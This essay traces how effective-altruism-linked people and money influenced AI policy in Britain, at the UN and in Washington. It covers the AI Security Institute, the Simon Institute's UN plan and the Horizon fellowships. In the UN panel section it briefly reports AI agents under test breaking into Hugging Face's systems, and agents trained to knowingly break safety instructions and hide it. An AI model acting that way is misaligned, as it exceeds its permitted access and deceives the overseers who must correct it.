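By then the prime minister was saying that the risks could extend as far as human extinction, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). But in the October speech he also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The New Statesman described his strategy as light rules and government investment, meant to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. The warnings therefore changed Sunak's rhetoric and spending, but his policy on binding rules stayed roughly where it had been in March.

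### What Politico found

In a September 2023 investigation, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, Laurie Clarke of Politico attributed much of this change to effective altruists. The evidence was a set of personal and financial ties, some much stronger than others.

Hogarth had the loosest tie to the movement. In an essay in the Financial Times that April, he had called for a slower race to "God-like AI", a view shared by many effective altruists. His career was in business. Tech Monitor reported that he had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment firm Plural, had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and would sell his AI interests before taking the job. He could have formed his views by following the industry closely for those five years, rather than through effective altruism.

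Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped Sunak prepare the summit, had spoken at an effective altruism conference. This is weak evidence too, because conferences invite outsiders and the leaders of AI laboratories had also spoken at the movement's events.

The money is better documented. The taskforce named four partner organisations in its first progress report, that same month:

- ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, belonged to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy.
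- The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.
- Trail of Bits is a commercial cybersecurity company.
- The Collective Intelligence Project works on giving the public a say in technology.

At least two of the four therefore depended partly on EA donors. Christiano also sat on the taskforce's advisory board, but so did a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

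David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped the taskforce plan its research and had received a grant from Open Philanthropy. Such grants typically pay for students and computing, and Krueger had worried about AI long before he received his.

Jess Whittlestone's case is stronger because it involves a post inside the government. She led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank with EA donors, and kept that job while on secondment to the government. CLTR was lobbying on the same subject. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* praised the white paper's promise and particularly welcomed its recognition that foundation models might need different rules from AI built for one industry. Secondments are common in Whitehall, and this submission was public. But an official who will return to a campaigning organisation has two employers' interests to consider, and the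 public should be able to see who funds both employers.

Politico also reported that Downing Street had seen a paper proposing licences for AI developers. Of the proposals, this one could have slowed developers the most, because they would have needed a regulator's approval before training or releasing certain models.

The best-known paper to discuss the idea that summer was *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included Whittlestone and Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI. The paper called for safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to the government, and some means of making companies comply, which could include licences. It also suggested initial standards, such as a risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts.

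### Did lobbying or events change the policy?

The government disputed that effective altruists had influenced its policy, and said Clifford was not part of the core movement. It may well be right about Clifford, but its reply doesn't address the evidence about partners and secondments, which concerns who paid people and where they had worked, not what they called themselves.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, instead told Politico that events had caused the change, not lobbying. The timing supports him. OpenAI released GPT-4 only fifteen days before the white paper came out, so officials had written most of it before they could see what the model did.

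The lobbying had also begun much earlier. In 2021 CLTR published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks to Britain that Toby Ord helped write. Jade Leung's GovAI staff profile lists the report's chapter on AI among her publications. The national AI strategy published that September included a sentence promising to take the long-term risk from AGI seriously, but no taskforce or summit followed at the time. Much the same people made much the same argument in 2023, and the obvious difference is that ministers had used ChatGPT by then.

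But people with EA funding brought about some of the events. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June. One cause was the extinction statement. An organisation with a large Open Philanthropy grant had written it and collected the signatures.

The network probably had more effect on what the government did than on when it acted. Ministers wanted experts within weeks, and EA donors had paid many of the few people outside the companies who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. Without these people, Sunak would still have been under pressure to respond to ChatGPT, but he might have turned to employment economists or specialists in discrimination, and held a summit about jobs or bias. Critics at the time complained about the summit's "narrow cast list" and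 its focus on doom, according to *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill's article for the Institute for Government, which still credited the prime minister with trying to lead.

Two other critics in Politico's article were themselves worried about AI. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes at Cambridge, and Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at the AI safety company Conjecture, feared that AI companies would capture the policy meant to restrain them and turn it to their own benefit. They had reason to fear this. Sunak had met three chief executives within two months of the white paper, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Licences can also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and testers that start-ups can't.

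Britain never introduced the licences, so they protected no one. It chose voluntary testing instead, which may have suited the companies even better. That choice is consistent with regulatory capture, but a government that badly wanted foreign investment could have made it without any lobbying.

### The institute and its new name

The taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute at the November summit. Companies give the institute access to their models, usually before release. The institute's staff try to make a model do dangerous things, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system, and tell the company what they find. The company then decides what to fix and when to launch.

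In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and persuaded skilled engineers to work for less than companies would pay them. Other governments and nonprofits use Inspect, its free software for running tests. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The US commerce secretary immediately announced the first rival, an American institute, at Sunak's own summit.

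In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Later that year Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former head of AI, became interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* presented his appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety.

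The institute's new name did not end its interest in the risk of losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026 AISI published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its two directors warned that AI building better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they were "highly uncertain", but thought that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them. Yudkowsky had made a version of this argument long before, but the institute could draw on three years of testing AI models.

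### Jade Leung's path, and who holds the posts now

Leung is the clearest example of a move from an EA-aligned organisation to the centre of British government. She helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. She then led governance work at OpenAI. According to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025), she left in 2023 to become the new institute's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 Starmer also made her his AI adviser.

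The UK government's short notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) describes her job as helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of transformative AI and prepare for its impacts. She reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her well-documented background shows something about her interests, but it doesn't show which of the two aims she pushed harder in private.

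Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, created the new taskforce to put AI at the centre of government. He was still looking for an AI adviser in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

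| Post in late 2026 | Holder | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's adviser on AI | Vacant in late October | Leung held it until September |
| Director of AISI | Henry de Zoete | Conservative adviser and technology entrepreneur |
| Chief strategy officer of AISI | Nate Burnikell | Civil servant |
| Vice-chair of AISI | Jade Leung | GovAI, then OpenAI |
| Chair of the AI Taskforce | Lord Vallance | Government chief scientific adviser |
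| Head of the AI Taskforce | Ollie Ilott | Civil servant, founding director of AISI |

De Zoete's career shows that the EA label explains little about some of these appointments. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he worked in Michael Gove's education department and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He also founded a company that helped people with their household bills. He then advised Sunak on AI, and Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he returned as the institute's director in August, when Beaumont went back to GCHQ.

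Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce, after working on Covid and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Ilott, whom Burnham's government put in charge of the new taskforce in August, had worked on Brexit and then on Covid, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) places the job in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

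Of the five people in the table, only Leung has a documented career in an EA-aligned organisation. Yet the two men who signed November's letter made much the same argument as EA-funded think tanks. The EA network may have persuaded officials who stayed in government after its own people left, or officials who test frontier models may become worried independently. The appointments don't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

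### Testing without powers

*Frontier AI Regulation* provides a rough measure of how much of the network's programme Britain adopted. Britain adopted the parts that the companies could accept voluntarily. AISI provides outside scrutiny by testing the models, and standards are coming. Britain left out the parts that could have stopped the companies, which were a general duty to register with the government and a regulator able to grant or refuse licences.

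In early 2024, in its reply to comments on the white paper, Sunak's government accepted that AI would eventually require legislation but said it wanted to understand the risks better first. Labour's manifesto that year promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. On that account, effective altruists and corporate capture had little to do with the lack of a law.

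Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, they report, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The next day it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

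Testing of this kind can delay a model only slightly. Suppose a company spends four weeks on its own checks before a launch, and the institute needs three. If both work at the same time, the institute adds no delay. If the institute needs five weeks and the company agrees to wait, the launch moves back by one week. The company may also launch sooner than it would have without the tests, because the testers have found faults it can fix.

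The summits produced more promises than rules, though some promises led to action. Many of the sixteen companies that made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024 have since reported on their practices to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Public reports make it easier to catch a company breaking its word, but they don't oblige it to delay anything.

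### The growth plan

Meanwhile the government was trying to get more AI built in Britain. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer adopted in January 2025. He recommended increasing publicly owned computing power twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. Clifford was Starmer's AI adviser until the end of July 2025, and Leung succeeded him in August. When Leung left, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and establishing Growth Zones across the country.

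The two advisers most often linked to effective altruism therefore helped to speed up the building of data centres. This is consistent with Landau-Taylor's prediction that officials who hear warnings about AI will decide they want more of it, but governments without any effective altruists have also tried to attract data centres, because they want investment and jobs. Starmer needed economic growth and would surely have found someone else to write a plan for it.

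The zones may not make more capable models arrive any sooner. If an American company builds a data centre in Wales that it would otherwise have built in Norway, the models trained there arrive at the same time. They arrive sooner only if a lack of planning permission or electricity was holding the company back everywhere, and Britain removed the obstacle before another country would have. Even then, Britain's contribution would be small compared with what the largest companies are building in the United States. The computing power that the government buys for universities and hospitals does even less to advance the most capable models.

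Britain has probably done little to speed or slow the race to artificial general intelligence, but its effect on how carefully AI is developed is more promising. Dozens of repaired vulnerabilities are a real gain, and the government's testers would know far less about frontier models if it had waited for a law before hiring anyone.

Burnham's statements go further than Sunak's. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on the same day as the institute's letter, he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; that developers should tell governments and the public about the risks; that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and that AI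 should do good and be kept from criminals. None of the four limits the speed of AI development, though a government that enforced the first strictly might have to stop some training runs.

The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. That is five times the sum that started the taskforce, though only part of it is for testing. Burnham has again asked the companies to be open with AISI and offered them its help, but he has not given it the power to require openness. He hopes to agree the compact while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but the leaders don't meet until that November, and he told MPs that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

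## Advice to the United Nations on future generations and AI

People and money tied to effective altruism also reached the United Nations (UN), whose officials have written about existential risk and unborn generations since 2021. The UN can't regulate an AI company unless its 193 member states agree to let it. But its documents show which ideas from philosophers and think tanks made it into agreements between governments, and which ones the governments left out.

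### Our Common Agenda and Toby Ord

In September 2020, for the UN's 75th anniversary, world leaders asked for a report on how the organisation should meet "current and future challenges". Secretary-General António Guterres published his answer, *Our Common Agenda*, a year later. He wrote of "long-termism", used the term "existential risk" three times, and proposed:

- a Futures Lab to study the long-term effects of policies and report on catastrophic risks
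- a special envoy for future generations
- a new role, speaking for future generations, for the Trusteeship Council, which had supervised territories on their way to independence and had been inactive since 1994
- a Declaration on Future Generations
- a report on global risks every five years
- a Global Digital Compact, which might cover regulating AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values"
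- a Summit of the Future, at which leaders would vote on the results.

UN officials consulted outside experts, including Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, who had recently published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Ord told them that "future generations" should not just mean today's young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than Covid, including existential ones. Guterres made both points in the report. Ord said afterwards that he had never imagined seeing so many proposals of this kind in one UN document.

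The match between Ord's advice and the report is good evidence that he had some influence, but many others also gave advice. In *Future Thinking and Future Generations*, a paper commissioned for Guterres's report, Steven and Francuz (2021) thank eleven people for their time and expertise, including Ord and Edith Brown Weiss, a legal scholar whose work had inspired Malta to propose a UN guardian for future generations.

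UN officials say their concern for future generations didn't come from effective altruism. A month after FTX collapsed, Lynch (2022) reported in *DevExplains* that they were trying to distance themselves from the movement. They pointed out that the UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war", and that hundreds of General Assembly resolutions echo it. One official added that the Futures Lab would plan five to ten years ahead, not thousands or millions. An insider cited Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, about a UN agency that defends people not yet born, as an inspiration, but another official denied that it had influenced the main authors.

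The officials are right about future generations. Governments promised at a 1972 conference in Stockholm to protect the environment for future generations. Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, suggested a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, but the proposal failed.

The Charter is a weaker explanation for the passages on existential risk. The Charter's drafters had war in mind, whereas Guterres grouped nuclear weapons, biological attacks and technology "gone awry" as possible existential threats. Bostrom and Ord had spent years arguing for that grouping. Ord's most likely contribution was therefore to extend an old concern for future people to the question of whether there would be any. Guterres did not use the new term consistently, however, and also applied it to large-scale disinformation.

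### The Simon Institute's plan

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank founded in Geneva in 2021, set out to turn Guterres's proposals into policy. The Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022), dated July of that year, is a rare written record of how a small group tries to influence the UN:

1. It sorted the report's 69 proposals, judged 15 relevant to the long term, and picked the seven that looked most useful and achievable.
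2. It found the officials in charge. David Kelly and Claire Inder, both in Guterres's office, had worked on *Our Common Agenda*. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, was the contact for the Digital Compact.
3. It offered them help, mainly reports and briefings. One of its staff also became a research fellow at the United Nations University, which gave the institute a formal way to contribute to an advisory board on reforming the UN.
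4. It sought support from governments and other groups through meetings, retreats and "dinners with key individuals".
5. It planned to bring in specialists, including GovAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to write or review the papers.

The institute wanted to keep the language on existential risk and future generations from being diluted, and to keep either subject from displacing the other. It feared that if the effort failed, governments might see these ideas as tainted or use them for other purposes.

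AI was not yet the institute's main concern. It gave "high" resources to the advisory board and the global risk report, but only "low to medium" to the Digital Compact, where it hoped to promote the safety of transformative AI. In 2023 it narrowed its work to AI.

The Simon Institute's money came almost entirely from donors who also appear in the AI companies' history. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and over $380,000 from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,461,194 over two years, which Good Ventures lists under risks from advanced AI. These grants total about $2.7 million, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. The institute is clearly EA-aligned by the funding test.

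This is common at the UN, where campaigners on many subjects write papers for overworked officials. The institute noted that Guterres's office had limited capacity, which makes a free, well-researched report more welcome. Officials and diplomats should still know who paid for it. The plan also mentions a Russian complaint that "selected elites" might set the summit's agenda in place of member states. Russia had its own reasons for saying this, but a few donors had paid for much of the advice.

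The institute did gain access. Digital Watch's profile *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* credits it with the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change, and with courses on AI for diplomats in New York and Geneva. The summit's texts only partly show whether that access changed what governments agreed to.

### What the member states adopted

Before the negotiations, Ord and three co-authors published a more detailed proposal, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). They asked governments to concentrate on four subjects: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. They argued that existential risks should be a central priority because people who are never born can't object. They also warned against a long list of "parochial interests and pet issues".

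Member states had put the summit back a year, to September 2024, to give themselves more time. They adopted three texts there, which the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) brings together. The advisers got some of what they wanted:

| What the advisers wanted | Who wanted it | What the states adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in the main UN text | Simon Institute | The Pact's opening refers to "rising catastrophic and existential risks" |
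| "Future generations" to mean people not yet born, however distant | Both | The Declaration covers "all those generations that do not yet exist", with no end date |
| Existential risk in the Declaration | Both | The word "existential" doesn't appear; states promise to prepare for "future global shocks" |
| A UN envoy or similar voice for future generations | Both | States "take note" of Guterres's proposal for an envoy |
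| A regular forum, and a review once per generation | Hale and colleagues | One high-level meeting, in the Assembly session that begins in 2028 |
| The safety of transformative AI in the Digital Compact | Simon Institute | A scientific panel, a Global Dialogue and support for human oversight of AI, but no mention of AGI or loss of control in the AI section |

The first two rows are real but small successes. The phrase "existential risks" stayed in the text through three years of diplomacy, but the Pact's opening doesn't list which risks are existential, so a delegate from a low-lying island could read it as a reference to rising seas. The Pact's heading on new technologies mentions risks from "their misuse", which doesn't cover losing control of a machine that nobody misused.

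The Declaration also became the kind of list that Ord and his co-authors had warned about. Its 32 numbered paragraphs include pledges on migration, gender equality, disability and the return of cultural property. These subjects matter to the governments that raised them and will matter to future people, but the Declaration treats everything as a duty to the future and so gives no special priority to preventing extinction.

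It is hard to say how far the advisers were responsible even for the successes. Guterres's staff had put existential risk in the 2021 report before the Simon Institute wrote its plan, and might have kept it in without help. The definition of future generations matches what Ord had urged since 2021, but Steven and Francuz also wrote about people yet to be born. Successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, would be better evidence than the final wording.

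The failures are easier to explain. By 2022, the United States and other leading members of the Security Council had effectively blocked the plan for the Trusteeship Council because they didn't want to reopen the UN Charter. Some poorer countries suspected that talk of the future was a distraction from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and development. On the day of the vote, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria proposed an amendment against interference in national affairs. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024), the amendment would also have played down the role of civil society, which includes groups like the Simon Institute. The Assembly declined to act on it.

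Richard Gowan, who followed the UN for the International Crisis Group, had predicted much of this in December 2022. He told Lynch that the team behind *Our Common Agenda* sincerely believed in its change of perspective, but he was "a lot less convinced" that most officials or diplomats were changing their thinking. He said the long term was fascinating to discuss at a diplomatic dinner party, but people didn't base their work on it the next morning.

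The summit mostly supports Gowan's view. Governments accepted undemanding language but avoided potentially burdensome duties. Two of Ord's co-authors, Hale and Slaughter (2024), were a little more hopeful, calling the outcome promising although it had brought no breakthroughs. The main exception is the Digital Compact, whose scientific panel and Global Dialogue have since become working institutions.

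### The advisory body on AI

A much broader group than the EA network backed the idea for the scientific panel and the dialogue. Guterres convened this group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak promised Britain's AI Safety Institute. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres had first suggested such a body in 2020, before ChatGPT or *Our Common Agenda* was released.

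The annex to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists Jaan Tallinn as a member. Other members included James Manyika of Google, who was co-chair; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; Mira Murati, then at OpenAI; and Abeba Birhane, a critic of the industry. Members served in a personal capacity and did not have to agree with every line of the report, which represents a majority consensus.

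The body made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue twice a year
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network to train people in countries with little AI expertise
5. a global fund for AI
6. a framework for sharing training data
7. a small AI office at the UN.

None of these would restrict a company that wanted to train a larger model. The terms of reference had allowed the body to recommend a new international agency, but it decided not to for now. It judged that the case for an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement had not been made, and that member states had little interest in an expensive one.

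The members listed what might change their minds: the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, systems that nobody could trace to an owner, and signs of "superintelligence", which they said today's systems didn't show. They conceded that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late. These passages contain the core of the AI safety argument, but the members treated it as a reason to keep watch rather than to act yet.

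Tallinn's membership of the body is weak evidence that he steered its report. The body recommended none of the restrictions on AI that he supports as a donor. He was one of 39 members, several of them from AI companies, and could probably do little more than keep loss of control on the agenda, which others may also have raised. The body's small secretariat depended on outside donors, who aren't named in the terms of reference.

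### The AGI panel of the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents founded in 1992, has also advised the UN, much more bluntly but with less authority. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post welcoming the Council's work on AI, compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison is generous, because the Council can only advise, while the Lords can amend and delay laws.

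The Council set up a panel of experts on AGI under Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a think tank. *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (The Millennium Project, 2025) announced the panel's report on 28 May 2025. Slides from June give the panel's view that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years" (The Millennium Project, 2025).

The report was addressed to the General Assembly, but the Assembly had not adopted it, and no member state has to follow its advice. Some news outlets still treated it as a warning from the UN itself, including NDTV in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. Glenn was still briefing the Council on AGI in May 2026.

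The panel has little documented connection to effective altruism. Tallinn wrote a commendation for Glenn's book on governing AGI, and dw2 reprints that commendation alongside praise from a former Assembly president and the chair of China's national committee of AI governance experts. The commendation shows sympathy for the book but doesn't make Tallinn a sponsor of the panel.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2026

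The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Simon Institute had made recommendations on the design of both. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, which now has 40 members. The members first met in March 2026, when Guterres told them they were "in a race against time", according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*.

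The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July, covers science, jobs, human rights, culture and security as well as catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Harm that AI causes on its own goes beyond the misuse that governments mentioned in the Pact's heading two years earlier.

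In an accident during the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which used the accident as a concrete case. In it, Bengio identified three conditions that researchers had long said could lead to loss of control, and that had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it.

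The panel blamed poor cybersecurity for part of the incident. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

This warning is much closer to what the Simon Institute hoped for in 2022 than anything in the Digital Compact. But the evidence came from a real incident, and a panel with members from every region assessed it. Britain's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions from its own tests. EA-aligned advisers may have helped create a place where the UN could hear the warning, though Bengio and his colleagues had their own reasons to give it.

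It is unclear whether governments will listen. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and will lose authority if it neglects either. It would lack legitimacy if it sounded like a campaign by rich countries' think tanks, and independence if it let governments soften its findings.

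The Global Dialogue is where governments are supposed to discuss what the panel finds. It first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, and companies, academics and campaigners also attended. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs' summary recorded continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

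### Could this have sped up AI?

It could have if Landau-Taylor is right that warnings make officials want more AI. Guterres has praised AI as well as warned about it. When he launched the panel's report, he said that AI could be "the most powerful engine for development" (United Nations, 2026).

American and Chinese leaders could respond to a UN message that AI matters by building frontier AI, but they already knew this from other sources, and investors were pouring money into AI well before the 2024 summit. Most other member states can't afford to compete at the frontier. The advisory body found that 118 countries had taken no part in any of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, and none of those countries had built a leading model.

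The Digital Compact does contain measures to spread AI. Governments said they would encourage partnerships to give developing countries better access to models, training data and computing power, and asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for this. If the UN helps a university in Ghana rent chips, its researchers may build a better tool for spotting crop disease, but this won't change when OpenAI or Google reaches its next breakthrough. The Simon Institute didn't ask for these measures in its plan.

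More seriously, a weak forum could delay a strong one. A government that doesn't want to limit its AI companies can say that the UN is already discussing the problem. AI would then arrive sooner than it would have under a treaty that governments might otherwise have negotiated. But the forum could also help produce such a treaty. The advisory body took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model because the panel's scientific reports gave governments a common starting point for negotiations.

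Neither effect is visible yet. The Dialogue has not stopped Andy Burnham from seeking his Manchester Compact through the G20, and no government has proposed UN inspections of its AI companies. So far, advice to the UN has probably not measurably changed when frontier AI will arrive. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue now have to find priorities that member states can agree on before the Digital Compact is reviewed in September 2027. Such an agreement could slow AI down only if it led governments to restrict the training or use of the most capable models.

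## Washington: funded fellows, think tanks, chip controls and the backlash

Washington has more power over the AI race than London or the UN because most of the leading AI companies are American, as are the designers of their best chips. Since 2019, Open Philanthropy has funded researchers who advise the US government and staff who work inside it. Some of them helped limit chip sales to China, the policy critics most often blame for speeding the race. EA-funded groups have also campaigned for state laws to restrain American companies.

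### Outside money and government staff

The Horizon Fellowship places people who know about AI or biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor and then helped to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre on AI and security. There he noticed how hard it was for technical experts to get a first job in policy. He explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

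1. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how Washington works and how to write for policymakers.
2. They talk to offices that might want them, and both sides decide whether they suit each other.
3. Horizon pays for them to work there full-time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates had $70,000.

Open Philanthropy ran the first round under its own name and recommended $2,869,940 for it in January 2022. It lists 15 fellows in that round. Five went into government and ten joined think tanks and other nonprofits. The government placements included Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the Pentagon's policy staff. Not all the fellows worked on AI, and one helped the health department run a programme of free Covid tests and masks. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023,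 according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The lending institution can keep paying the employee's salary, and the agency may reimburse it. The law helps the government fill posts that need unusual skills. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the central personnel office, so outsiders can't easily count them.

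Politico drew attention to these arrangements in October 2023 with Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted licences for AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows would make Congress worry about distant dangers and neglect rules that would restrict the companies immediately.

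The placements are well documented, but their effect on legislation isn't. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets the host office decide what a fellow works on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones. But a fellow can have influence without instructions from a donor. If a senator has only one AI expert on staff, that person's view of which risks matter will probably carry a lot of weight. Drafts of bills showing what each fellow had added would be better evidence of their influence than a list of names.

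Horizon was one of several new organizations in Washington. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the new AI policy think tanks there had links to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on advanced models and others wanted tighter chip controls. The links varied a good deal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through an Open Philanthropy grantee, while Eric Gastfriend, who had helped start Harvard's effective altruism group, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

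### CSET, RAND and the White House

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Grants of $8 million and $38.92 million in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million, slightly more than the Examiner later reported. Jason Matheny, the first director, came from the intelligence agencies. He hired Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy, along with a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology.

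In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained why it funded CSET. It thought national security officials were too interested in technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped better advice would correct this, but worried that CSET might draw too much attention to AI and bring about harmful regulation before anyone understood the subject. Seven years later, critics accuse Open Philanthropy of causing both problems.

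Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then took over RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $32 million for technology policy between 2023 and 2025, starting with $5.5 million and then $10.5 million in 2023. It gave a further $14 million for biosecurity. Matheny could spend these gifts at his discretion.

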